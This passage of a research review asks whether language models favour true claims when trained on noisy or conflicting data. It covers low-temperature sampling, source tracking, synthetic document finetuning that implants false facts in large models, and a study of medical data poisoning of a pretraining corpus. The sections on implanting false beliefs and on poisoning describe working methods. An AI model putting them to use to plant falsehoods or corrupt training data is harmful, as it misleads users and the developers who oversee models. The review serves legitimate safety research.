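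Liu and Lu raised the share of wrong answers in the training data to 80% in a similar task. The network then answered new problems poorly. But when they kept only the dominant frequency in each neuron, its accuracy on new problems was nearly perfect. The network had learned the rule, but the parts that stored the errors were interfering with it. So a test that uses only a model's outputs can underestimate what the model has learned.

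Something similar happens in small language models. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained one on 40,000 sums of four-digit numbers, 5% of them wrong. A wrong entry might give 3012 + 2473 as 7143 instead of 5485. By step 4,000 the model predicted the first digit of the correct sum for almost all of the corrupted problems, though those sums never appeared in training. After about step 5,000 it began to memorize the wrong sums, and by the end it reproduced nearly all of them. Even then, the correct digit could be read off an intermediate layer about half the time, before later layers replaced it with the memorized one. The low error rate strongly favored the true rule, and Du and colleagues expect that rule to fail at much higher error rates.

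### Imitators that beat their teachers

If a model learns to imitate people who make mistakes, can it do better than any of them? Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, gave conditions under which it can. (The lead author is not the Zhang of the 2016 experiments.) Their simplest case is one noisy expert. With probability ρ the expert picks at random from the set Y of all possible outputs, and otherwise answers as a perfect expert f* would. The probability that this expert gives output y to input x is

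f_ρ(y | x) = ρ/|Y| + (1 − ρ) f*(y | x),

where |Y| is the number of possible outputs. With ten possible answers, one of them right, and ρ = 0.9, the expert gives the right answer 19% of the time and each wrong answer 9% of the time.

A model that learns this distribution perfectly is exactly as good as the expert, since it makes the same errors at the same rates. A model trained on several experts who contribute equally learns their average, which can't exceed the best of them. Zhang and colleagues state this as their Proposition 1.

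Something has to happen after training, and in their account it is sampling at a low temperature. Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly a model favors its more probable outputs when it generates text. Software usually raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 1 nothing changes. As T falls, the largest probability grows at the expense of the others, because raising numbers to a high power widens the ratios between them. If one answer is twice as probable as another, the ratio is 2 at T = 1, 4 at T = 0.5 and 1,024 at T = 0.1. Near zero the model practically always returns its most probable answer, which for a model that matches frequencies is the commonest answer in its training data. (The proofs in *Transcendence* use a slightly different formula that has the same limit.)

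By Proposition 3, a model trained on data from a single noisy expert always outperforms that expert below some temperature. Every wrong output has probability ρ/|Y|, and a correct output has that amount plus its share of 1 − ρ, so correct outputs rank first as long as ρ is less than 1. Lowering the temperature shifts probability to the top-ranked outputs, which are all correct. The result depends on the expert's errors being spread evenly over every possible output, as the formula assumes.

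Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained models with 50 million parameters on the moves of human games from the website Lichess, written out as text, without telling the models the rules or the players' ratings. One model was trained only on games between players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. They then estimated each model's rating from games against the chess program Stockfish.

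At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models both played at a rating of about 1500, far above anyone in their training data. They did so only at low temperatures. The gain came mostly from a few positions in each game. Averaged over all positions, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points, but in some positions it rose by more than 5. This fits the idea that weaker players mostly choose reasonable moves and occasionally make blunders that differ from player to player, so the blunders disappear when the model picks the most common move.

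The third model didn't rise above 1500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes random slips, but a 1500 player doesn't play like a 2000 player who slips. The stronger players may all lack the knowledge that separates them from masters, and a vote can't supply it. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, the moves in the third data set were less varied than in the other two. This fits their explanation, though the evidence comes from only three models.

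### Experts who are right 40% of the time

Suppose a model learns from experts who each answer a question correctly 40% of the time. In one case, the errors are scattered over ten wrong answers, each appearing 6% of the time. In the other, everyone who is wrong gives the same wrong answer, which appears 60% of the time. The model matches these frequencies in both cases. The table gives the probability that it generates the correct answer.

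| Temperature | Scattered errors | One shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 99% | 16% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

At a temperature of 0.5, for example, the software squares the probabilities. The correct answer gets 0.4² = 0.16. Ten scattered errors get 10 × 0.06² = 0.036 in total, but the shared error gets 0.6² = 0.36.

The experts are equally reliable in both columns, and the model has learned equally well. Lowering the temperature amounts to a vote among the experts, as in Condorcet's theorem. When the experts share an error, the model ends up worse than every expert it learned from.

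The errors don't have to be spread very widely. If 40% of experts are right and the rest split evenly between two wrong answers, each wrong answer has only 30% and the correct one wins. The correct answer loses once more than two thirds of the mistaken experts give the same wrong answer, because two thirds of 60% is 40%. In the earlier example of Australia's capital, 80% of mistaken people said Sydney. With 40% of people right, Sydney would have 48% of the answers, and a model at low temperature would name it every time.

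Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) stated explicitly in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* that a low temperature removes errors only if they are uncorrelated. They invented many facts about fictional people and places, and created simulated experts who each knew a fixed share of them and held a random false belief in place of each fact they didn't know. They then trained the language model GPT-2 on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always chose the most probable next token. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy was close to that of the individual experts.

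The number of experts mattered because each one repeats the same false belief whenever a fact comes up. With five experts, on average one is right about a given fact and four are wrong in different ways, so often no answer is more common than the rest. For about a third of the facts (0.8⁵), none of the five knows the answer. With 100 experts, about 20 agree on the truth and the other 80 are spread across different wrong answers.

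Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that people who don't know a subject often share their misconceptions about it. They therefore propose another way for a model to surpass its sources, which relies on experts writing mostly about what they know. If people who are wrong about a topic seldom write about it, the correct answer can be the most common one in the text even though most people don't know it. In their simulations, this worked even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, as long as there were enough experts with different specialties.

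### Random tokens are not false claims

In studies of language-model pretraining, "noise" usually means something different. Web text contains broken formatting, strings of code and other debris, which researchers imitate by mixing random tokens into clean text. *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025) studied GPT-2 models trained on web text with random noise added, for instance at 5%, and found only modest increases in loss.

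Random noise can even make a model's loss rise sharply and stay high, which in practice ruins the model. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, trained models with about 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters on text with random tokens inserted. Some of these runs failed in this way, but none of their runs on clean text did. Failure was more likely when the noise consisted of only a few different tokens, and in models with more layers. A 35-layer model failed in 15% of runs with just 5% noise.

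In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained models briefly on artificial sequences that had some structure but no meaning, then on ordinary text in which random tokens had replaced some of the passages. At a noise level of 15%, a prepared model with a billion parameters needed up to 49% less text to reach the same loss as an unprepared one. During the noisy training, the prepared models gradually relied less on random tokens to predict other random tokens.

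We can't infer much from these results about whether models prefer true claims. A string of random tokens contains no claim, so it doesn't compete with the correct answer to a question. It also looks nothing like ordinary text, so a model can learn to treat it separately. The wrong answer 2x + 11, however, appears in a fluent derivation where the correct answer would be, and takes probability from the correct answer. A model could be very robust to random tokens and still repeat every common falsehood in its training text, or it could avoid those falsehoods and not be robust to random tokens.

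Rolnick and colleagues had seen a comparable difference in images. Adding mislabeled CIFAR-10 photographs lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adding randomly labeled photographs from a related collection lowered it about half as much, and adding randomly labeled images of pure static did not lower it, however many the researchers added.

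## Whether models track reliable sources rather than consistent facts, 2023 to 2026

Adding randomly labeled static to a network's training photographs does little harm because the network can tell the two apart. A language model may likewise be able to tell careful writers from careless ones, since their writing often looks different. Careful writers tend to be right about many things, so the model could favor true claims because it has learned to recognize the kind of author who makes them, whether or not those claims are consistent with each other.

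Inferring how reliable an author is helps a model predict text. Suppose half of the documents in a corpus come from authors who are right 90% of the time, and half from authors who are right 10% of the time. The first claim in a document then has a 50% chance of being correct. If it is correct, the author is 90% likely to be reliable, and the chance that the second claim is correct rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. If the first claim is wrong, the chance falls to 18%.

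The model still answers correctly 50% of the time on average, as frequency matching requires, because the two cases are equally common. But its answer now depends on the preceding text, so it could be correct much more than half the time when a question reads as if a careful author wrote it.

A model can also compress text by inferring its author. In the earlier example with 1,000 algebra problems, each document needed one bit to mark it as right or wrong, and clues about the author let a model save part of that bit. This saving would be the same even if the correct rules were no shorter than the false ones, because it comes from identifying the author.

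### Groups of truthful authors

In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed that models learn "personas", groups of authors whose writing shares features. No author is right about everything, so a model needs to connect authors who are right about different subjects to form a general notion of truthfulness. Joshi and colleagues argued that a model can do this only if truthful authors resemble one another.

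Joshi and colleagues tested this with invented arithmetic operators. Each had two possible meanings, and the researchers chose at random which one to call true. For example, an operator applied to 3 and 2 might give 5 under its true meaning, addition, and 1 under its false meaning, subtraction. Simulated agents wrote the equations, and each equation began with a token identifying its agent. Truthful agents used the true meaning at least 80% of the time, and untruthful agents at most 20%. The researchers then trained a small four-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models, from scratch on these equations.

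One experiment had seven agents, A to G, and four operators. The training data showed A, B and C using all four operators but D to G using only the first three, so the network had to extrapolate how D to G would use the fourth. In one version of the data, A and B were truthful about every operator and C about none. In the other, A, B and C were each truthful about only two operators, with little overlap, so no group of agents was truthful throughout.

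When the data contained a truthful group, the network gave true answers about the fourth operator for G, who had been truthful about the first three, and false answers for D, who had not. Without a truthful group, this pattern did not appear. The network even tended to give false answers for G, because G's record was closest to that of A, who used the false meaning of the fourth operator.

Joshi and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. Just before the network answered, one probe identified the first digit of the true answer that differed from the false answer with at least 92% accuracy. Another identified the corresponding digit of the false answer with at least 79% accuracy. Control probes for unrelated operators were about 46% and 25% accurate. The network apparently computed both answers and then selected one based on the agent.

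This experiment shows that a network can group authors who agree, but not that it prefers the group that is right. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" would not change the equations. Joshi and colleagues also made the two meanings about equally hard to compute. The compression argument depends on true answers being simpler in real text, which they leave open.

Their evidence from a larger model is less controlled. They trained the chat model Alpaca on correct answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with a misconception. On other questions from the set, which covered unrelated facts, human graders found that the share of truthful answers rose from 32% to 58%. Training on false answers lowered it to 7%. Some of the gain may come from patterns in the test, where "no" is often the right answer. On a separate collection of misconceptions, training on correct answers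 raised the score only from 54% to 59%, within the margin of error, while training on false answers lowered it to 31%.

### True statements beside true statements

Joshi's network received a token identifying each agent. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) removes that identifier and assumes only that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones.

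Their evidence for this tendency in real text is thin. In 2,913 news articles, two events from the same article were both labeled "false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. If an article accurately reported that a strike didn't take place, the strike would be labeled "false", so the figure is little help in studying mistaken authors.

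The experiment itself is cleaner. Each training example consists of two statements, such as the capital of France followed by Churchill's nationality. With probability ρ both are correct. Otherwise, the program replaces both answers with random ones. A model that ignores the first statement can give the second correct answer a probability of only about ρ. If there are very many possible answers, a model that uses the first statement to tell which kind of example it is reading lowers its average loss by

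−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits.

The saving is largest at ρ = ½, where it equals the full bit needed to mark a document as right or wrong. At ρ = 0.99, the value Ravfogel and colleagues used in their main runs, it is only about 0.08 bits.

Even this small advantage was enough for a one-layer model to learn to distinguish true examples from false ones, which it did in two phases. Within the first 1,000 batches of training, it memorized the correct answers and gave them a probability near 100%, even after a false statement. After about 7,500 batches, its internal activity abruptly began to distinguish true examples from false ones linearly, meaning that a weighted sum of the activity was enough to tell them apart. At about the same time, the model became less likely to give the correct answer after a false statement. Detecting the falsehood had this effect because false statements in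 the training text were followed by more false statements.

Ravfogel and colleagues worked out the mechanism in a simplified version of the model. A subject and its memorized answer add partly opposite quantities to the model's internal state, which partly cancel when the statement is true. A later step, normalization, rescales every state to the same length. Little remains after a true statement, so rescaling amplifies the signal for the next answer and the prediction is confident. More remains after a false statement, so the prediction is more spread out. They proved that the linear distinction between true and false statements could not arise without normalization in this simplified model.

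Larger models behave similarly, though perhaps for different reasons. When two false sentences preceded a factual statement, Meta's Llama 3 8B gave the correct completion a probability about 4.5 times lower than after two true sentences. Shifting its internal state in the direction that separates true from false raised the probability again. Ravfogel and colleagues also examined saved versions of the model Pythia-6.9B from different points in its training:

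| Training step | Correct completion ranked first | Probe score for true or false context (0.5 = chance) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 |

The two phases overlap here, and the researchers found no evidence that normalization produces the distinction in this model.

In these experiments, the "true" answer for each subject is the one that occurs most often, and the false answers are random. The one-layer model detects whether a statement agrees with what it has memorized. If the false examples had used one fixed wrong answer per subject and had been as common as the correct ones, nothing in the data would have shown which set was true.

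### When the better-written version wins

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested whether the style of a text affects how much a model learns from it. They invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting sets of facts, covering birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer. Five biographies in one style gave the first set, and five in another style gave the second. They then trained LLaMA-2-7B on all the biographies and counted how often it gave the first version of a fact a higher probability than the second. Because both versions were equally common, a model with no preference for either style would favor the first 50% of the time.

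The model favored facts from newspaper-style biographies over those from novel-style ones 63.9% of the time, and over those from social-media posts 60.7% of the time. It favored correctly spelled text over poorly spelled text 59.5% of the time. It showed almost no preference between newspapers and scientific reports (50.3%). The preference for newspapers over novels was just as strong when the test sentences were written like a novel, so the model wasn't merely matching the style of the question. In a series of Pythia models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size, reaching 77.3% at 6.9 billion parameters.

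Compression of the facts can't explain these preferences, because neither version of an invented person's life is shorter to describe. The model learned formal text faster, so such text may be easier to learn from, but a further experiment suggests that agreement with other text also matters.

In that experiment, each biography began with the name of an invented newspaper from one of two groups. For some of the people, Li and colleagues added biographies that didn't name a newspaper, most of which supported the first group's version. They then tested the model on people for whom it had seen only one biography from each group. The model favored the first group's version, and did so more strongly when the added biographies had been more one-sided. When the added biographies supported both groups equally, the preference stayed near 50%.

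The preference for newspaper style disappeared when the additional biographies supported the newspaper and novel versions equally, and the model favored the novels when nine out of ten biographies supported them. These results came from further training an existing model. Li and colleagues didn't test whether pretraining creates preferences in the same way.

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) found a similar effect when random strings, rather than writing style, identified the sources. They gave famous people random aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on questions about the aliases. Separate documents defined the aliases, and each definition began with one of two random strings, used as tags. Every definition with the first tag agreed with the answers to the questions,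 and none with the second did.

In a second stage, the model trained only on correct definitions of new aliases, each with one of the two tags. It then answered questions about aliases with the first tag more accurately than those about aliases with the second. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs. The second stage contained no questions, so relying more on one tag's definitions could not have reduced the loss during that stage. The model had evidently learned in the first stage which kind of document to use. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training changed how the model learned from later text.

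A tag's overall reliability could outweigh the evidence about a particular alias. When the first tag was right for 95% of aliases and the second was wrong for 95%, the model absorbed the first tag's wrong definitions more than the second tag's right ones, even though its training questions contradicted the wrong definitions and supported the right ones.

The effect became noticeable at about a billion parameters. It weakened with larger batches, but so did the model's general performance. One explanation the researchers offer is that, after the first stage, an update on a reliable-looking definition also improves the model's answers to related questions. Their measurements of the updates fit this, but don't establish why it happens. A simple account based on trust also doesn't easily explain why the model, when asked directly who an alias referred to, did better on definitions with a third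 tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag.

These studies used fictional or disguised facts, and the effects may be weaker when a claim contradicts what a model has already learned. In later experiments that implanted false facts in large models, the credibility of the source mattered little.

### Storing both versions

If a model chooses between sources when it answers, it has to store more than one version of a fact. Pham and colleagues, who trained models on conflicting biographies, looked for where those versions are stored, focusing on attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. For each conflict, they found the 30 heads that contributed most to the answer the model hadn't given, and amplified those heads' output fivefold. Across four models, this switched the answer in 84% to 99% of conflicts about invented people, but in only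 48% to 78% of conflicts about real people and events.

The model therefore contained both versions, and the weaker one could often be recovered. Pham and colleagues then looked for attention heads that affect the answer across conflicts in general. Intervening on the heads that were important in at least half of the conflicts changed far fewer answers, between 3% and 29% for real subjects. The researchers suggest that separate circuits hold the competing facts and that the stronger signal determines the answer.

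This resembles Joshi's finding that a network computes both answers before selecting one. But it isn't evidence against selection by source. Neither of Pham's biographies was more reliable than the other, so a component that favors reliable sources would have had no basis for choosing between them.

### Telling the two explanations apart

The explanations make different predictions when only one of the two kinds of clue is available. In each case below, the competing versions are equally common:

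| Training text | Compression predicts | Source tracking predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered errors, no clues about the author | Correct answers favored | No preference |
| One false rule, no clues about the author | No preference | No preference |
| Arbitrary facts, one version from reliable-looking authors | No preference | That version favored |
| One false rule, used by reliable-looking authors | No preference | The false rule favored |

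The experiments of Li and Krasheninnikov correspond to the third row and support source tracking. For the first row, *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) matched the format and surface quality of correct and incorrect solutions. The larger models still showed a modest preference for correct answers over random errors. A model's ability to recognize careful authors can't easily explain this preference, but Krestnikov did not establish that compression causes it either.

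Both mechanisms could operate at once, and none of these experiments varied source reliability and consistency independently. A direct test would train a model on text in which authors with a poor record state the true rule and authors with a good record make scattered errors, then ask it new questions in each style. If the model made more errors in the style of the authors with a good record, source tracking would be the stronger influence. Correct answers in both styles would favor compression.

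The last row describes a community whose members share a false theory, write carefully and agree with one another. Compression gives the truth no advantage here, as with any single false rule. Source tracking may make matters worse, because a model cannot check an author against the world. In these experiments, an author's reliability amounts to agreement with other text, which members of the community supply for each other. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could gain support in this way.

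One advantage of source tracking over compression is that it can confine a false theory to certain texts. If the community that holds the theory is small and writes in a recognizable way, a model can learn to predict the community's claims only in that community's texts. The model might continue a document that calls the Moon landing a hoax with the claim that the Earth is flat, and still answer an ordinary question about the Earth correctly. Tagging training documents by source would make this separation easier.

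Containment depends on the false claim appearing mostly beside other false claims. Authors who are right about nearly everything else also repeat some mistakes, and then neither the style nor the surrounding statements indicate that the claim is false. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) points to the same weakness in rating a source as a whole, since its credibility can differ from claim to claim. A model that has learned to rely on such authors would learn their mistakes too.

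## Consistent falsehoods taught to large models, 2025 and 2026

The experiments on sources mostly avoided claims that contradict what a model has already learned. If true claims have an advantage because they are consistent with one another, it should be difficult to teach a large pretrained model a false law of gravity, even with thousands of new documents that all state it.

Researchers have tested the effect of consistent falsehoods on large models with synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model further on many generated documents that all assume the same false fact. They developed the method for AI safety research, for example to see whether a model behaves differently when it believes that nobody is testing it.

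### How to implant a false fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters. One was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Another was that gravity weakens with the cube of the distance instead of the square, so that doubling the distance between two objects would cut the force between them to an eighth instead of a quarter.

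The process starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the false fact is true, including background, supporting reasons and consequences. In the cake description, bakers also use frozen butter and add boiling water to the batter. The gravity description may have to specify whether the Earth's year changes length or something else keeps it the same. Otherwise, the documents could contradict each other on such questions.

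A language model then lists types of documents that might mention the fact, such as academic papers, news articles and textbooks. It comes up with specific ideas for each type, writes the documents, then critiques and revises them. For each fact, Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens in total, which cost about $80 to generate.

The researchers mixed these documents with 40,000 pages of ordinary web text. They also put the same short tag at the start of every synthetic document and excluded the tag from the training loss. These two measures allowed the model to learn the false fact while associating the tendency to mention it with the tag. Without them, the model tended to bring up the fact when asked about something else.

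Finally, the researchers trained the model on the mixture to predict the next token, as in pretraining. They adjusted a relatively small set of added parameters and left the original 70 billion fixed. In most experiments they trained each model on only one false fact. Its synthetic documents spanned many genres and fictional authors but all asserted that same fact, so the errors were as systematic as the researchers could make them.

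### Four grades of plausibility

Slocum and colleagues sorted the facts by how hard they thought each would be to implant. The model's knowledge cutoff is the date when its original training text ends.

| Grade | Number of facts | Example of a false fact |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the cutoff | 5 | The US abandoned its "Liberation Day" tariffs days after announcing them in April 2025 |
| Event before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in August 2022 |
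| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law |

The grades are rough, since the false claims about oven temperature and gravity both count as egregious, although one contradicts a kitchen convention and the other a law of physics.

False claims about events after the training cutoff are weak evidence of how well models resist falsehoods. No earlier text contradicts these claims, and the original model often favored the false version before any extra training. The researchers had picked real events that came as a surprise, so it seemed more likely that they hadn't happened.

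### Three tests of belief depth

A model could repeat a false sentence without connecting it to anything else. Slocum and colleagues therefore measured belief depth, the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one learned in pretraining. They tested whether the model applies the fact in related tasks, maintains it when challenged, and represents it as true in its internal activity.

For the oven temperature, the related tasks included writing code for a smart oven and advising on safety in a commercial kitchen. The model also had to estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how long ovens last at their working temperature. Another language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer was consistent with the false claim or the true one. The researchers discarded ambiguous answers, so a belief rate of 80% means that 80% of the remaining answers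 were consistent with the false claim.

The models generally used the implanted facts in these tasks, though results were weaker for egregious facts. The false law of gravity even affected the models' estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

The researchers challenged models by telling them that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In other tests, they asked the model to find the errors in a text that stated the falsehood, or had Claude argue against it over four turns. Models mostly kept their beliefs in the three more plausible grades of falsehood. Kansas voters rejected the abortion amendment, but a model trained on the opposite still answered, after the warning, that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. A model that had only received the false story in its prompt gave the true result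 in the same test.

Slocum and colleagues confronted the models with true facts that contradicted the implanted ones. The models generally kept the false belief and tried to reconcile the two, often with vague remarks about nuance. If models judge claims by how well they fit with everything else, as Kelly's essay suggests, then pointing out a conflict should weaken a false belief.

Reasoning at length before answering also barely changed belief in false facts. The researchers implanted six of them in Qwen3-32B and had it write up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning before it answered. In one case, the reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but the model still answered 450°F. The model switched between the true and false claims while reasoning at most 10% of the time, usually toward the truth on egregious falsehoods and toward the falsehood on more plausible ones.

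Across several families of models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the larger models believed the same six false facts at least as strongly as the smaller ones, even though larger models have learned more facts that could conflict with a false one. Slocum and colleagues suggest that this is because larger models learn more from a given amount of new text.

The internal tests used probes like those in the experiments on truthful authors. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements usually classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false, except for the most egregious claims.

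A stricter test looked for any linear signal that could separate the implanted falsehoods from true statements. The researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and added 20 facts they had not implanted to the test set. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one. The probes identified most of the falsehoods from the model's activity, but they missed all the events after the cutoff and three of the five events before it.

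Even if a probe can detect a falsehood, the model may not disbelieve it. The synthetic documents contained words for surprise much more often than ordinary web text does, and Slocum and colleagues think the probes partly relied on this. Including implanted true facts reduced the problem, because a probe then couldn't succeed just by recognizing synthetic text.

### What made the documents effective

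Slocum and colleagues varied the documents to find out which features affected how strongly models believed the false fact. They began with poor documents that contradicted the description of the false world in places, supported the fact only vaguely, and contained obvious placeholders such as "[Name Here]". They then had Claude revise the documents to improve one feature at a time. Belief rose substantially when the documents were made more consistent with the description or stated the false fact more directly, and much less when they were made more realistic.

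Of these experiments' results, the one for consistency comes closest to comparing scattered errors with systematic ones. It fits the idea that models absorb a falsehood more easily when the documents agree on it. But frequency could also explain the result, because a document that departs from the false story may support the target claim less often. Separating the two explanations would require keeping the number of false statements the same and varying only whether they agree. For example, one set of documents could always give 450°F as the baking temperature, while another gave a different wrong temperature in each document.

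The apparent credibility of the documents had little effect on the models' belief. Belief stayed about the same when the researchers replaced all the people and institutions in the documents with famous ones or believable fictional ones, or removed them. Replacing technical terms with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, though this also made the documents more generic.

This seems to conflict with the finding that motivated the test, that models can learn to rely more on reliable sources (implicit meta-learning). But Slocum's documents all agreed with one another, so the model never had to choose between a credible source and a doubtful one. In the earlier experiments, the model could also learn the sources' track records from the training data, whereas Slocum's test changed only their names and affiliations.

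Models applied a false claim more widely when the training documents presented it in more varied settings. The researchers kept the total at 40,000 documents and changed the number of different prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the original description. Models trained on these paraphrases gave the false answer to direct questions about as often as the others did, but they were much less likely to use the false fact in related reasoning, such as the bakery estimate.

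Models typically began to believe a false claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents about it, or about 1 million to 5 million tokens. With 10,000 documents, belief measured by direct questions was already high for subtle false facts and for false events set before the cutoff. For egregious false facts, belief increased with more documents and with more distinct ones. One of these facts was that programmers widely use an "ignore below" comment to make reviewers skip parts of their code. After training on 40,000 different documents about it, the model gave answers consistent with it 80% of the time. The rate was 50% when the model trained on only 2,000 documents, repeated to keep the amount of training equal.

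These amounts apply to text added all at once after pretraining, with half of the documents about a single fact. They don't show how much false text would produce the same belief if it were spread through the pretraining data.

### Where implanting fails

The model trained on the inverse-cube law used it to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when the researchers asked it to criticize a text that stated it. Other egregious facts were unreliable in similar ways. In one test, the researchers showed models full descriptions of the false world and the true one and asked which was more likely to be real. Models with implanted egregious facts did not consistently choose the false world, although their answers to direct questions often fitted it. Slocum and colleagues conclude that implanted facts that contradict basic knowledge about the world remain brittle.

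This is the best evidence so far that a large body of consistent truth can make it harder to teach a model a consistent falsehood. The new documents about gravity were as consistent with one another as those about Kansas, and the training was the same. The main difference was what the model had already learned.

The model's prior knowledge differed in several ways at once, though. Pretraining text states the inverse-square law very often, and it also contains a lot of material that depends on the law, such as explanations of satellites and planetary orbits. Both could make the law hard to replace, but only the second involves true claims fitting together. A model that merely matched frequencies would also be harder to train out of a common claim than a rare one.

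Slocum and colleagues found that the original model's probabilities were a good predictor of how strongly it would believe each false fact after the extra training. Before that training, they gave the model multiple-choice questions with one true answer and one false one, and recorded the probability it assigned to the false answer. This probability accounted for about 60% of the variation between facts on most measures of later belief. The model's ratings of how plausible each fact was were a weaker predictor. The probability of an answer depends on both how often the model has seen the competing claims and how well each fits its other knowledge, so the result doesn't separate these two influences.

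The two egregious examples show how one might separate the effect of a claim's frequency from the effect of its connections to other facts. Many recipes give 350°F for cakes, but little else depends on the number. If connections to other facts make a truth harder to overwrite, the oven temperature should be easier to overwrite than the law of gravity. The transcripts fit this prediction, since one model kept to 450°F through a long chain of reasoning while another found the error in the inverse-cube law. But the models and tests differed, so this evidence is only suggestive. A proper comparison would need many pairs of true claims that are equally common in the pretraining text but differ in how much else depends on them.

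### Denials and corrections in the training text

Real training data usually contains both a false claim and its correction. Slocum and colleagues did not train a model on a mix of documents asserting a false fact and documents asserting the true one, so their results don't show how much true text would prevent a false belief.

The researchers added disclaimers to the false documents. In one version, they wrote that the document was synthetic and had been inserted to make language models believe something false. In a longer version, they also listed which parts were untrue. These disclaimers lowered belief in egregiously false claims but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible ones. When asked directly, the models easily identified such documents as untrustworthy, but they apparently did not use this ability during training.

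A different instruction worked. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which a system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of a chat) told it that the facts were false and that it must pretend they were true. Once they removed the prompt, the model no longer gave the false answers. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. If so, the model can confine a falsehood to one kind of text, as it can with claims from a recognizable community, when the training text gives it a suitable way to do so.

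Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, trained models on documents that presented a claim but flagged it as false, and found that the models came to believe the claim anyway. One of their six claims was that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100-meter gold medal in 2024. According to a news report on the study, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false* (2026), the average belief rate across the six claims was 88.6% when warnings merely called the claims false, and 39.9% when the documents also stated the true fact, for example that Noah Lyles had won. The report describes the effect of these specific corrections as limited. Repeating the warnings many times, or presenting the documents as fiction or as the work of a debunked conspiracy website, did not remove the beliefs.

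The difference makes sense for a model that learns by predicting text. A warning leaves the false story in place, so the model still has to learn to predict its details. A correction adds a competing answer, which takes some of the probability. The corrections come closer than the warnings to a test with contradicting text, but they appeared in the same documents as the false claims, so the result doesn't show what would happen if separate documents disagreed.

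The wording of a denial may matter too. *gabeorosan's Shortform* reports a small informal follow-up in which models mostly ignored a plain statement that a document was false. Belief fell significantly when the text named a known fiction author as the writer, or when a credible expert called the claim false. Similar clues accompany falsehoods in real text, so a model may have learned to use them in pretraining.

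### Falsehoods supplied in the prompt

Synthetic document finetuning needs a new round of training for each set of false facts. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe whatever appeared in a marked part of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about many false facts. The prompt before each document stated the false fact that the document assumed. They tested the model on false facts it had not seen in training.

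An answer counted as belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, the original model did so 9% of the time. The rate was 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. Adding documents about the same facts raised the rate less. In a separate experiment with 40 facts, it rose from 21% with one document per fact to 32% with 500.

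The model had no body of documents supporting the new facts, so it couldn't have learned them from agreement between texts. In training, though, the text after each prompt had consistently agreed with the fact stated in the prompt. The model may have learned that statements in that position are reliable, much as other models learned to rely on tagged sources. It believed the facts less deeply than when the researchers trained a separate model on each fact. It was more likely to abandon a fact when a user pushed back, and its belief was weakest for egregious facts and for events after its knowledge cutoff.

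### Medical misinformation in pretraining data

In ordinary pretraining, a false claim competes with the true text around it from the start. Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data poisoning*, simulated an attack on The Pile, a large public collection of training text, by replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered text were more likely to spread medical errors. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of language models in medicine, reports that harmful responses to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard benchmarks did not change.

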